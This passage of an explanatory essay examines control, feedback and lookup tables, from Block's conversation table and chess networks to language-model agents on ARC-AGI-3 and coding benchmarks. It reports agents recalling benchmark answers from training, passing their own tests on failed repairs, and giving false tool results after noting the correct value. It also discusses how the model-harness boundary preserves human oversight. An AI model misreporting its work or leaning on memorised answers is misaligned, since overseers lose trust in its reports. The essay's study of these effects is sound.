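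But look-ahead does not always decide the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, determined which move the same network would have chosen if it had stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer favored the right move but the final output did not. The evidence of look-ahead was nearly as strong in these puzzles as in the solved ones. The later layers tended to favor safe, quiet moves, while the solutions usually involved a sacrifice.

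Sandmann and colleagues then shifted the activity in one late layer to give less weight to the opponent's threats. This change recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it fixed 519 failures and caused 129 new ones. It also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so it did more than recover solutions the network had already found. Puzzles reward aggressive moves more often than ordinary games do, so the change might make the network play worse overall.

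These findings complicate the earlier contrast between a predictive controller, which works out each action as it goes, and a frozen network, which applies a law fixed in advance. Leela's frozen weights fix its response to every position, but calculating that response can include working out later moves. A table with the same responses would make the same moves without that calculation during play.

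### A table of every conversation

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that could hold a conversation by looking up its replies in a table. Its makers set a maximum length, such as an hour of typing, then list every possible conversation of that length in which the machine's replies are all sensible. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with it and types the next line. After the judge's second remark, it finds a conversation that begins with all three lines so far and types the fourth. At each step it searches for an exact match to the whole history, as in the Brute's tree of Atari games.

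Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had similarly pointed out in 1956 that a machine could in principle pass Alan Turing's conversation test by looking up every reply in a kind of dictionary that took into account the conversation so far. They thought such a machine would not match the usual idea of thinking.

Block used the example to argue against defining intelligence as the ability to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. His machine has that ability, but he considered it no more intelligent than a toaster, because all the intelligence in its replies belongs to the people who wrote them. If he is right, whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

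The table would be enormous. *GAZP vs. GLUT* considers conversations of twenty remarks, each ten words long, with a vocabulary of 850 words. This allows 850^200 conversations, or about 10^586. The machine needs only one reply to each history, so the table could list just the judge's half, but the judge's ten remarks still allow around 10^293 possibilities. Even the judge's first remark could take 2 × 10^29 forms, about 460 trillion times the number of positions in the seven-piece tablebase. Most of these would be nonsense, but the table would have to include them because the judge could type any of them.

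Block knew that nobody could build the machine, but argued that it only needed to be possible in principle. This seems right for a definition of intelligence, since one imaginary exception is enough to refute a definition. The machine's size matters more when someone suggests that a real system might work the same way.

### Replies based on size

In 2009, the computer scientist Hector Levesque made the point with addition. He was replying to a related thought experiment by John Searle, in which somebody follows written rules to answer questions in Chinese without understanding them. Levesque imagined a person who cannot add but has to give the sum of a list of numbers, with the help of a book. With twenty numbers of ten digits each, there are

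(10^10)^20 = 10^200

possible lists. The observable universe contains around 10^80 atoms, so a book with an entry for each list could not exist.

A much smaller book would work if it listed the 100 sums of two single digits and explained how to work through the columns and carry. But a person who learned and followed these instructions would be adding. Levesque concluded that nobody could produce the right sums across this whole range without some ability like this. The smaller book still contains a table, but the person uses it hundreds of times for each list, as one part of a procedure.

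The argument is easy to make for addition because everyone knows a short procedure for adding numbers. Nobody has written down such a procedure for conversation, but people converse, so something the size of a human brain must be able to do it without the table.

Stuart Shieber, another computer scientist, used similar reasoning in 2007 to defend Turing's test. A few good answers could be luck, but a judge who chooses freely from a huge range of questions is in effect sampling the machine's answers, so a long run of good ones is strong evidence of a general ability. An enormous table of stored answers could also pass, but this possibility is ruled out if we assume that the machine's storage does not grow exponentially with the length of the conversation.

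A rough calculation shows how weak that assumption is. Shannon estimated that ordinary English carries about one bit of information per letter. On that basis there are about 2^n likely remarks of n letters, and a table with one bit of storage for each needs 2^n bits. If the universe could store 10^120 bits, a generous figure, the longest possible table would cover

n = log2(10^120) ≈ 399

letters from the judge. That is about 70 words, or half a minute of speech. A universe with a million times the capacity would add only 20 letters.

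Drew McDermott (2014) challenged Block's conclusion rather than the existence of the table. For the example to be fair, he required that the table be exhaustive and not depend on tricks, and that people not have produced its entries by acting out the conversations. The replies then have to come from a program. If that program is a computational model of a human mind, an automatic process could run it in advance on every possible conversation history and store each reply. Programmers use the same technique on a small scale when they store results to save time, as the designers of ACAS Xu did.

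McDermott argued that anyone who credits the original program with mental states should credit the table with them too, because the table is only an optimized version of that program. Block could answer that the program did the thinking beforehand and that the machine does none when it looks up a reply. The disagreement is partly about whether intelligence has to be at work when the machine replies. Tablebases raise the same issue, since building the seven-piece table took five months of calculation and looking up a move takes almost none.

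### What a small size rules out

*Ruling Out Lookup Tables* turns the argument from size into a general test. Any finite set of correct answers could have come from a table, so the answers alone cannot rule one out. But a table has to grow with the number of cases, while a program that calculates the answers can stay the same length. In the counter game, the table above stops at a pile of seven, but the rule "divide the pile by three and take the remainder" covers piles of any size.

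Suppose that a table stores every tested input and output in the shortest possible code. If it has M entries in total and the i-th distinct entry appears n_i times, it needs at least

Σ n_i · log2(M/n_i)

bits. With N tests whose inputs and outputs are all different, this is 2N·log2(2N). A program of 10,000 bits that passes 502 such tests therefore cannot be a table of this kind, because the table would need at least 10,011 bits. The program might still calculate something other than the intended function that happens to agree with it on every test.

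The bound applies only to tables that store their inputs. By this formula, the seven-piece tablebase would need over 50 bits per position, or more than 2.6 petabytes. The real tablebase takes up less than a hundredth of that because it does not store the positions. The software calculates from each position where to find its result. A commenter on the post raises a similar problem with calculated indexes. A safer comparison is with the shortest encoding of the answers alone, which can be small if the answers follow a pattern.

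At 32 bits per parameter, the weights of Ruoss and colleagues' network hold about 8.6 billion bits, or 0.56 bits for each training estimate. The tablebase uses fewer bits per position, so the network's size alone does not rule out that it has stored a compressed copy of much of its training data. Its success on new positions is stronger evidence that it does not just look up stored answers. John Tromp has estimated that chess has about 4.8 × 10^44 legal positions, which is more than 10^34 for every bit in the weights. A table of answers for all of them, compressed as tightly as the tablebase, would be far too large to fit in the weights.

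A system can also handle far more cases than it could list if it stores a few examples and fills the gaps between them. The nearest-entry table for the one-number plant did this without planning or a model of the plant.

This method works poorly in the counter game. For a pile of eight, the nearest listed pile is seven, so the player would take one counter and leave the opponent a winning position. Neighboring piles need different moves. Chess is often like this too, since shifting one piece by a square can turn a winning move into a mistake. It is therefore unlikely that the network solved 95% of the puzzles just by copying the best move from the most similar-looking stored board.

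But training might lead a network to treat two boards as similar because both allow the same kind of sacrifice, even though the pieces stand on different squares. The network could then play very well on new boards by filling gaps between examples that are similar in this sense. So if a small network plays new positions well, it does not store a complete list, but it might still not plan ahead or have a model of the game. The evidence that Leela's network looks ahead comes from Jenner and colleagues' interventions. Mészáros and colleagues' network usually made legal moves even on boards with far more knights than any it had trained on, which is some evidence that it learned general rules for how pieces move.

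### Whether the conversation table controls anything

Block asked whether his machine is intelligent, not whether it controls anything. Suppose the table's makers want every conversation to be about football, and choose replies that lead any judge back to the subject. The judge's remarks depend partly on the machine's earlier replies, so the loop is closed. When the judge brings up the weather, the machine looks up a reply that returns the conversation to football. If this works whatever the judge brings up, the topic passes the disturbance test and the table controls it in the control-theory sense.

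A table could also reply sensibly and follow the judge from one subject to the next. Its replies would depend on what the judge typed, but it would not control the topic. An entry for every possible conversation history is therefore not enough for control. The entries must also push the controlled quantity, here the topic, in the right direction.

By the same definition, a complete table of sensor histories with suitable entries could control an aircraft. Block could accept this without changing his mind about the machine's intelligence, since a thermostat controls a room's temperature and few people think it is intelligent.

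The arguments from size do not affect this conclusion, because the definition of closed-loop control sets no limit on how much a controller may store. Block's table would stop controlling anything after its hour, though, because its rows are histories of limited length. A chess program can keep using a tablebase throughout a 584-move win because each row is a position.

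## Language-model agents in unfamiliar games

Like Block's imaginary machine, a large language model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, but it calculates the reply using frozen weights instead of looking it up. A model combined with software that acts on what it writes is called an agent, and it can do more than converse.

### The agent loop

Engineers call the software around the model a harness. When an agent plays a computer game, the harness converts the screen to text and sends it to the model with a record of earlier moves and their results. The model writes a reply that includes a move. The harness makes that move in the game, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. This cycle repeats until the game ends or the harness stops it.

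Let the context c_t be all the text the model receives at step t. Leaving randomness aside, the loop is

u_t = π_θ(c_t)

c_{t+1} = h(c_t, u_t, y_{t+1})

where u_t is the model's reply, y_{t+1} the next observation, θ the frozen weights and h the harness's rule for updating the context. The robot hand's controller had the same form, with the activity of its recurrent units in place of the context. But training determined how the hand's network updated its memory, whereas engineers write much of h.

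| Part of a control loop | In an agent playing a game |
|---|---|
| Plant | the game |
| Sensor | harness code that turns each screen into text |
| Memory | the context |
| Controller | the model, plus the harness's rules about what to keep and when to stop |
| Actuator | harness code that enters the move |

The weights retain nothing from earlier calls, so the agent can learn a game's rules only if the context includes its earlier findings.

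Some agents are open-loop. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of HuggingGPT, which plans all its tool calls from the user's first request and doesn't revise the plan as results come in.

### Games that come without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a collection of 135 simple computer games for testing AI systems. Each screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colors. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Players get no explanation of what the keys do, what the shapes represent or how to complete a level. A model's instructions are little more than "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The foundation publishes 25 of the games and keeps 110 private, 55 of which it uses to test companies' models.

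Ten members of the public tried each game once, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that every game met this standard. A typical person would not get a perfect score, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

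The score for each completed level is

(human actions / agent's actions)²

where the human figure is the median among the people who completed the level. If that median is 10, an agent that takes 20 actions scores 25%. One that takes 50, the most the foundation allows, scores 4%. An agent can earn a little extra for beating the median on a level, and later levels count for more.

When the games came out in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to the paper's April revision. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) warns against comparing scores from before and after April 14, when the foundation replaced the second-best tester's count with the median and republished 15 games. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on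 ARC-AGI-3*.

An agent could get a perfect score on the public games without looking at them, by replaying recorded moves. This works, as it did on the old Atari emulator, because the games are deterministic and nothing moves until the player acts. The foundation released a program that scores 100% by replaying human moves, and the foundation never counts public games in its official results.

Success on the private games is much better evidence that the agent uses what it observes, because it has no recording to replay and random play almost never wins beyond the easy first levels. The agent has to try actions, see what they do and work out the rules.

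However, these games hardly test whether the agent can correct for disturbances, because they have none. Feedback instead helps the agent learn how the plant works. The one-number plant x_{t+1} = x_t + b·u_t shows the difference. Suppose the state starts at 8 and b is 5, but the player doesn't know b. An action of -4 sends the state to -12, which reveals that b is 5. An action of 2.4 then brings the state to exactly 0. The player needed one observation to learn the rule, and could have carried out the rest of the plan without any more.

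Astra's notes contain plans of this kind, such as three changes to make to a mechanism in a fixed order, but Astra could still be checking the result of each step. In a different harness that let it run code, it wrote one program to predict the movements of patrolling guards and another to compare those predictions with the screen. A stricter test would wait until the agent had learned what a key does, change the key's effect partway through a level, and count the moves the agent took to adjust.

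### The same weights in two harnesses

On the day ARC Prize reported 62.7% for Astra, it also reported 99.9% with a different harness. The standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The second, called the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own features for managing the context. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and when the record gets too long, it condenses it. These are the percentages on the private games at each setting for how much the model reasons:

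| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

ARC Prize listed both top scores as the best to date. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels.

OpenAI had already reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol. In July, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Sol also spent less time reasoning before each move, because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch.

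That would explain why extra reasoning mattered so much to Astra on the standard harness and so little on the other, since a model that has lost its earlier conclusions has to work them out again. It doesn't explain why the Provider Adapter still raised the score by more than 60 points with reasoning effort set to none, when there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve. ARC Prize did not test the adapter's two features separately.

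The score depends on the model and harness together. The weights were the same in both harnesses, so they can't account for the difference of about 36 points at maximum effort. The harness alone doesn't explain the score either, since Sol had similar help from OpenAI's harness and scored only 38.3%, on games that are easier than the private ones. The adaptive rule for the one-number plant also did worse when somebody wiped its memory, although the stored number was not the controller.

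A comparison between models therefore needs the same harness for each. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, though only Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is the fair comparison. But the standard harness isn't a neutral measure of the weights either, because it discards the models' past reasoning. OpenAI says it trains its models with that reasoning retained, so the harness tests them in conditions they weren't trained for.

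Some harnesses also raise scores because people put knowledge of the games into them. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how its designers hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried the harnesses on the other games. On a variant of one game, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, the same model scored 0% with and without the harness. ARC Prize keeps specially built harnesses off its official leaderboard for this reason.

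### Answers a model has already seen

Private games also become weaker evidence if developers train their models on many similar ones. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that this happened with the two earlier versions of the test. While reasoning about one of those puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 correctly used the test's number code for colors, although its instructions didn't mention the code. The designers tried to make the third version's private games unlike its public ones, but nobody outside the companies can check what the models trained on.

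Coding tests offer a clearer case of recall. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 software problems from open-source projects. The agent receives a description of a bug and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests check its solution. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported that models had seen some of the problems and answers in training.

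OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. The tests for one problem required a new parameter called "edit_only", which the description did not ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of the software.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models, including Claude Opus 4.5, for up to 15 turns about each problem. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem. Gemini 3 Flash produced details of both the problem and its fix when given only the problem's ID number. OpenAI also found that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen, but this does not show that they solved most of the 500 problems from memory.

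The audit also found flawed tests or descriptions in 59.4% of 138 problems that an earlier model often failed. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it found much less recall, but later estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too.

An agent that remembers a repair can still open the right file, find the lines and check that its edit was applied. Its actions depend on what it observes, but the important part of the solution was stored in advance. A robot arm that corrected its path toward a remembered place combined feedback and memory in the same way.

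### Taking feedback away

Recall may help explain why coding agents sometimes do as well with less feedback. These agents usually edit the code, run tests and revise. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave three agents 200 SWE-bench problems and varied how often they could run code. On one set of 100 problems, Claude Code solved 63% without running any code and 64% with no limit. The other agents showed no significant difference either.

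The restricted agents still read files and saw the results of their edits, so they had some feedback. The two commercial agents also finished 54 to 66% of the problems with a single edit, which left little for feedback to correct in many cases.

To check whether leaked answers explained the result, Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with an older open model that had finished training before SWE-bench Verified appeared. It solved 10% of the problems with or without running code. This is a weak check, because the problems came from an earlier benchmark published in 2023, and the repairs had been public on GitHub even longer. The model also solved so few problems that its score had little room to fall.

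Another finding suggests why the feedback helped so little. On the problems the commercial agents failed, 81 to 100% of their solutions passed the agents' own tests. Similarly, the employee who held his thermometer under the cold tap got a fine reading even though the batch was bad.

Better tests do help. *ExecCritic* (2026) compared sources of test feedback on SWE-bench Verified. The figures are percentages of problems solved:

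| Source of the tests | Repairs by GPT-5.6 | Repairs by Qwen-3.5-35B |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | 81.5 | 61.2 |
| Tests written by Qwen-3.5-35B | | 57.3 |
| Tests written by GPT-5.6 | 85.7 | 65.3 |
| The benchmark's own tests | 89.7 | 69.4 |

Qwen did worse with its own tests than with none, just as a thermostat with a bad thermometer can control temperature worse than a fixed heater setting. Some of the gain in the last row may come from the flaws OpenAI found, because feedback from a hidden test can reveal a requirement missing from the description.

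*WorldLeague* (2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol on physical tasks, with and without telling it whether its actions had succeeded. On one task, the model placed an object and confirmed the placement at its 41st decision when it had full feedback, but when feedback was hidden it reached the limit of 52 decisions and still had not confirmed the placement. On another set of tasks, hiding the feedback did not change the score. The model had only one attempt per task in each condition, so these results are little more than anecdotal.

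### False and late feedback

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, kept everything in the agent's loop the same except the information that came back. The agents searched a Wikipedia-like collection to answer questions that required facts from several pages. They received the right passages, no passages or passages from the wrong pages. Scores measure how closely an answer's words match the correct one, out of 100:

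| Feedback | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| True | 44.8 | 65.8 |
| None | 22.3 | 52.7 |
| False | 4.7 | 2.8 |

Both models relied so heavily on the passages their searches returned that they did far worse with false passages than with none. When only the early passages were false and later searches returned true ones, Qwen's score recovered to 39.1. An unreliable calculator had a similar effect on arithmetic problems. These are old models, but *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) also found that agents sometimes question a false result, mention the correct value and then give the false one as their answer.

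The experiment shows that the agents react to observations. Their searches determine which passages they read next but don't change Wikipedia, so the closed loop affects only the agents' own information.

Timing matters more when the plant keeps moving. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Gym-Anything-RT*, built 100 small games that continue while the model is thinking. In one, the player types a code by clicking on keys that drift around the screen. Leading models often take over ten seconds to choose an action. Astra's results depended strongly on the clock:

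| Condition | Games passed |
|---|---|
| Normal speed | 9% |
| Slowed down 64 times | 57% |
| Paused until the model acts | 75% |
| Normal speed, with permission to run code | 31% |

Astra had the skill to win most of these games, but its corrections arrived too late. More reasoning barely helped at normal speed. When Astra could run code, it wrote small programs that monitored the screen and acted between its replies. In the keyboard game, its program found each key and clicked on it within 200 milliseconds. The program, which Astra had designed during the task, then ran the fast feedback loop.

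Agents can also make poor use of accurate, timely feedback. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, planted complete solutions where agents would come across them. In over 90% of attempts at AppWorld, a set of tasks that use simulated apps, agents saw documentation of a command that returns the solution, but they used the command in fewer than 7%. On command-line tasks, they found the solution in 79 to 81% of runs and used it in 37 to 50%. Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents look for the information they expect and rarely change strategy when they find something else. Some agents may have avoided the solutions because using them looked like cheating.

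*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that small models became more likely to repeat a command after seeing it fail. Most of the effect came from having the wording of the failed command in the context, where the model could copy it. The copycat driver makes the same mistake when he keeps braking because he braked a moment ago.

### The Cartesian cut

In April 2026, *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* argued that the weaknesses of language-model agents come partly from where their control is located. It starts from the nervous system, which evolved to regulate behavior through feedback. Circuits in the spinal cord and brainstem quickly correct posture and breathing. The cerebellum adjusts movements using past errors, and other loops choose between competing actions. The cortex adds predictions that influence these older loops without replacing them. All these parts keep their own internal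 state and exchange signals continuously.

Language models developed in the opposite order. They first learned to predict text, and engineers then connected them to tools. The harness often handles memory, permissions, retries and the decision to stop, and the model receives information about these only if the harness puts it into text. The paper calls the boundary between model and harness the Cartesian cut, after Descartes' division between mind and body, though it makes no claim about minds.

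This account predicts that small changes to the harness can greatly change what the agent does. The ARC-AGI-3 results fit this prediction well, and so does an earlier experiment in *Agent-Environment Alignment via Automated Interface Generation* (2025). In that experiment, removing one part of the interface lowered success on simulated household tasks by about 32 percentage points.

The paper also argues that a narrow channel of text limits how well the model can guide fast or subtle control. Astra's results on the moving games are consistent with that, but they show a problem of speed, and a faster model might do much better through the same channel. Keeping the hidden reasoning helped on ARC-AGI-3, but OpenAI describes that reasoning as a series of messages in the conversation, so the Provider Adapter let more text through the same channel.

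The agents may still exercise control. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* describes their operation as closed-loop control, and many ordinary controllers have a similar cut. For example, engineers chose the TCV network's targets and a separate controller formed the plasma, but the network held the plasma in place.

The paper also does not recommend that every agent resemble a brain. A clear boundary lets people record what an agent does, restrict its tools and stop it. Moving more of the control into the model might make the agent more robust but would leave outsiders fewer places to intervene.

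The paper predicts that the boundary between model and harness will fade in any case. When developers train models by reinforcement learning on long tasks with tools, the models can learn when to stop, what to record and how to recover from a mistake. Companies also increasingly sell a model and its harness as one product. OpenAI's retained reasoning is an example. OpenAI trains its models to work with it, and ARC Prize could preserve it between moves but could not read it.

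## Whether correcting errors is enough to be credited with control

A household thermostat corrects errors in a room's temperature with a fixed rule and one bit of memory, and most engineers would say that it controls the temperature. Philosophers and computer scientists have often required more, such as reliable success, a response the system learned for itself, or the capacity to change its own policy. Several of their accounts are about purpose, action or agency, so they bear on control only indirectly. A requirement that rules out the thermostat may also rule out a frozen network, and a lookup table will probably meet a requirement that the thermostat meets.

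### Purpose as feedback

The oldest account, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), defined purpose by what an object does, whether it is an animal or a machine.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" narrows the concept of behavior in steps. Behavior is any change in a thing relative to its surroundings. It is active if the thing itself supplies the energy, which excludes a thrown stone and a marble rolling back to the bottom of its bowl. Active behavior is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", where a goal is a final condition in which the thing reaches a definite relation to another object or event. Finally, purposeful behavior is teleological if it uses negative feedback, meaning that the thing's current distance from the goal controls what it does next.

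A torpedo that seeks its target meets all these conditions. A clock does not, even though its maker had a purpose, because its movement isn't heading toward any final condition. A snake striking at a frog has a purpose but gets no feedback during the strike, which is probably over before a signal from its eyes could change it. The essay is slightly inconsistent, because it also suggests that all purposeful behavior requires negative feedback. It probably means that the snake has to see the frog at some point, if only before it strikes.

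By this definition, the thermostat, the collision-avoidance table and the network that held the plasma at TCV all have a purpose, regardless of how they acquired their responses. The walking oscillators resemble the clock, and a robot arm that executes several actions per observation resembles a snake that strikes repeatedly.

A system can have a purpose in this sense, and respond to its errors, without reaching its goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a patient with a damaged cerebellum who tries to lift a glass of water to his mouth. His hand swings more and more widely as the glass gets closer, and the water spills. They compare him to a machine whose feedback overcorrects.

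The philosopher Richard Taylor thought the definitions were far too broad. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (Taylor, 1950), he noted that a perfectly still object would count as "behaving" if the things around it moved. He also doubted that anyone could identify a machine's goal without tacitly relying on what people want from it. For example, a torpedo that misses its target and sinks also ends up in a definite relation to another object, the seabed.

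In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor's objections to their earlier paper with the example of a car following a man down a road to run him over. They asked what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behavior if sensors and mechanical controls were steering it instead of a driver. Taylor answered with an account of purpose based on belief and desire. He used "belief" so broadly that a man who sits on a chair without considering whether it will hold him still believes that it will. A thermostat presumably has no beliefs even in this broad sense, and people disagree about whether any neural network does.

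The disturbance test removes part of Taylor's difficulty about goals. The torpedo turns if its target moves, but not if the depth of the seabed changes. The test works less well when several quantities change together. A thermostat keeps both the room and its own sensor near the setpoint, so an experimenter has to heat one separately, for example by putting a candle under the sensor, to find out which temperature the thermostat corrects.

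Another critic, Israel Scheffler, later pointed out that the goal object may not exist. A cat can wait for a mouse at an empty mousehole, although there is no mouse for it to reach a definite relation to. The simulated robot arm that reached for the missing salad dressing raises the same problem, but the evidence suggests it was heading for a remembered place, which was still there. A similar explanation is less plausible for the cat, because it would mean that the cat only wanted to be near the hole.

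Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, argues that a goal must originate in an agent, and that cybernetics, the study of feedback in animals and machines that grew partly out of the 1943 essay, left this agent out. On this view, artifacts get their purposes from the people who make or use them, while organisms have their own, so the plasma network's goals belong to the researchers who wrote its rewards. But this objection concerns where the goals came from, and a network can still correct errors measured against somebody else's goal, as a thermostat does for the householder.

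### Readiness and repeated success

In 1978, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that a bodily movement is something a person does, rather than something that happens to them, when the person guides it while it is under way. His example was a driver whose car is coasting downhill. The driver is satisfied with its speed and direction, so he never touches the controls. He is still guiding the car, because he is prepared to intervene and in a position to do so effectively.

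The example explains why the feedback law and the recording for the one-number plant differed even when their runs were identical. Only the law would have corrected a push if there had been one. Likewise, if the driver of the coasting car were asleep, the car would follow the same path as it does with Frankfurt's driver, at least until the road bends.

A frozen policy can be ready in this sense without changing or being conscious of anything. Its readiness consists of how it would respond to observations that have not occurred on this run. The collision-avoidance system may report "clear of conflict" for an entire flight and still be guarding against a collision, provided it would respond well to dangerous situations.

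Frankfurt distinguished guidance by an agent from guidance by a mechanism in the agent's body. He regarded the widening of a person's pupils in fading light as purposive, but not as something the person does, because a mechanism guides it. He did think that a spider acts when it walks. Corrections by a thermostat or a frozen network seem to count as guidance by a mechanism. Whether a network ever acts, as the spider does, depends on what makes something a whole agent, and his example of the driver does not settle that.

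More recently, the philosopher Joshua Shepherd has treated control as a matter of degree. Roughly, an agent has control to the extent that its behavior can repeatedly match its intention or plan across a large and well-chosen range of circumstances. To apply this account to a thermostat or a network, one has to substitute its target for an intention.

The one-number plant shows how much depends on the range. Start the state at 8 again, and let the push on the second step be any whole number in a given range. Count a run as a success if the state ends within 0.25 of the target, 0:

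| Controller | Pushes from 0 to 8 | Pushes from -8 to 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback law | 9 of 9 | 17 of 17 |
| Six-row table, nearest entry | 9 of 9 | 11 of 17 |
| Recording | 1 of 9 | 1 of 17 |

The table has as much control as the law over the narrow range but much less over the wide one, because it does nothing about negative states. Similarly, the networks trained on 100 CoinRun levels had nearly complete control on those levels and much less on new ones. Someone therefore has to decide which circumstances count, and a developer and a critic may choose differently.

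Breadth of generalization matters directly on Shepherd's account, because control partly consists of succeeding in unfamiliar circumstances. It matters little on the 1943 account by Rosenblueth and colleagues, because a thermostat that works in one house has feedback toward a goal just as much as a network that can fly a hundred types of aircraft. They did rank behavior by how well it predicts, as when a cat runs toward where a mouse is going to be, but a narrow system can predict well too. For them, success in unfamiliar circumstances is at most evidence of feedback, and sometimes weak evidence, since a program can get through a new maze without feedback by planning a route from one picture and taking no further input.

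Treating repeated success as enough for control has the opposite weakness, because it would credit the walking oscillators with controlling the walk fairly well. They kept a robot moving without sensing anything, apparently because the robot's own dynamics absorbed many errors. Shepherd also requires that the agent's plan produce the success in the right way, not by a fluke, but relying on a robot's springs is not obviously a fluke.

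### Control judged from outside

The accounts so far do not depend much on what happens inside the controller. *Selection vs Control* (Demski 2019) treats this as a general feature of control, which it contrasts with selection. A selection process tries out options, measures how good each one is, and outputs the best. Bad attempts along the way only waste time. A controller, such as a heat-seeking missile, takes only one path through the world. Each action affects which actions are available next, and no action can be taken back.

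Training is mostly selection, and running the trained network is control. Demski's example is a network trained in a physics simulator to control a robot. Go-Explore depended on the same difference, because its search could go back and try again but the finished network could not.

Demski judges a controller by how effective it is, regardless of what goes on inside. His examples follow a rough order, starting with a bottle cap, which keeps water in but has virtually no sensors or actuators. A thermostat has a feedback loop, and a plant resembles a very complicated thermostat. A guided missile may also have a simple model of the world. A chess program goes further by running a selection process inside a controller, since it searches through possible moves but can play only one. He suggests that a measure of "control power" could rate bottle caps very low and thermostats high, even though neither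 searches.

On this view, whether Leela's chess network really looks ahead would not affect its status as a controller, because a table with the same responses would be exactly as effective. But a controller takes only one path, so measuring its effectiveness from outside means comparing that path with others it might have taken, and Demski admits that the choice of alternatives is subjective. For example, a recording is highly effective in a deterministic Atari game but nearly useless with sticky actions, so it counts as a good controller only if one leaves out the games that depart from what was recorded.

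He also admits he is somewhat confused about the distinction, and suggests it may separate two kinds of analysis rather than two kinds of object. An investigator can study a chess program both as a controller that has to beat its opponent and as a search through a tree of moves.

### Who built the response

On stricter accounts, control also depends on where the response came from. In 1988, the philosopher Fred Dretske distinguished the event that triggers a response from the structuring cause, which is whatever gave that event its effect. When a thermostat lights the furnace, the trigger is the falling temperature, and the structuring cause is the work of the people who designed and wired the thermostat.

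Dretske wanted to explain how a creature can act for reasons of its own. He thought the creature needed a history of learning in which an internal state came to cause some movement because that state indicates something about the world. For instance, a rat might learn to press a lever when a light comes on because pressing it then brings food. The thermostat has no such history, and neither does the collision-avoidance table, whose designers calculated its scores. Instincts do not qualify either, because natural selection built the connection between state and movement before the animal was born.

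Under this view, freezing the weights should not count against a network, since a structuring cause normally lies in the past. A rat that learned about the lever last month can press it for the same reason today without learning anything more. Reinforcement learning also looks fairly similar to the learning history Dretske described, because it strengthens connections that have led to reward.

Degrave and colleagues trained their network in simulation and then ran it at TCV. It is harder to say whether that training is part of the TCV controller's own history. Someone who identifies the network with its weights can say that it learned to hold the plasma, while someone who regards the controller at TCV as a new device can say that it arrived with its responses already in place, like an animal with an instinct. Dretske's distinction between the two causes is useful on either view, but his theory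 of reasons does not settle which is correct.

### Whether a frozen policy would adapt

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, classify as agents systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe fails this test, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse on ice. It stands between two squares, and the cheese is in the right-hand square 90% of the time. The mouse goes where it chooses 75% of the time and otherwise slips the other way. Choosing right therefore finds the cheese with probability

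0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and choosing left with probability 0.30. If the ice changed so that the mouse slipped 75% of the time, the two figures would swap. A mouse that had time to learn about the change would start choosing left.

In the one-number plant x_{t+1} = x_t + b·u_t + d_t, the disturbance test varies d, while Kenton and colleagues' test varies b and gives the system a chance to detect the change. Suppose b changes from 1 to -1, so that every action has the opposite effect. The fixed law u = -0.5x still responds to every observation, but each response increases the error, so a starting value of 8 grows to 12, 18, 27 and beyond.

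Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a thermostat whose heater starts to cool the room. The thermostat still switches the heater on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But if the designers had known about the change, they would have built the thermostat differently, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. They say that a trained policy with frozen weights will not in general be an agent either, but the policy together with its training will be.

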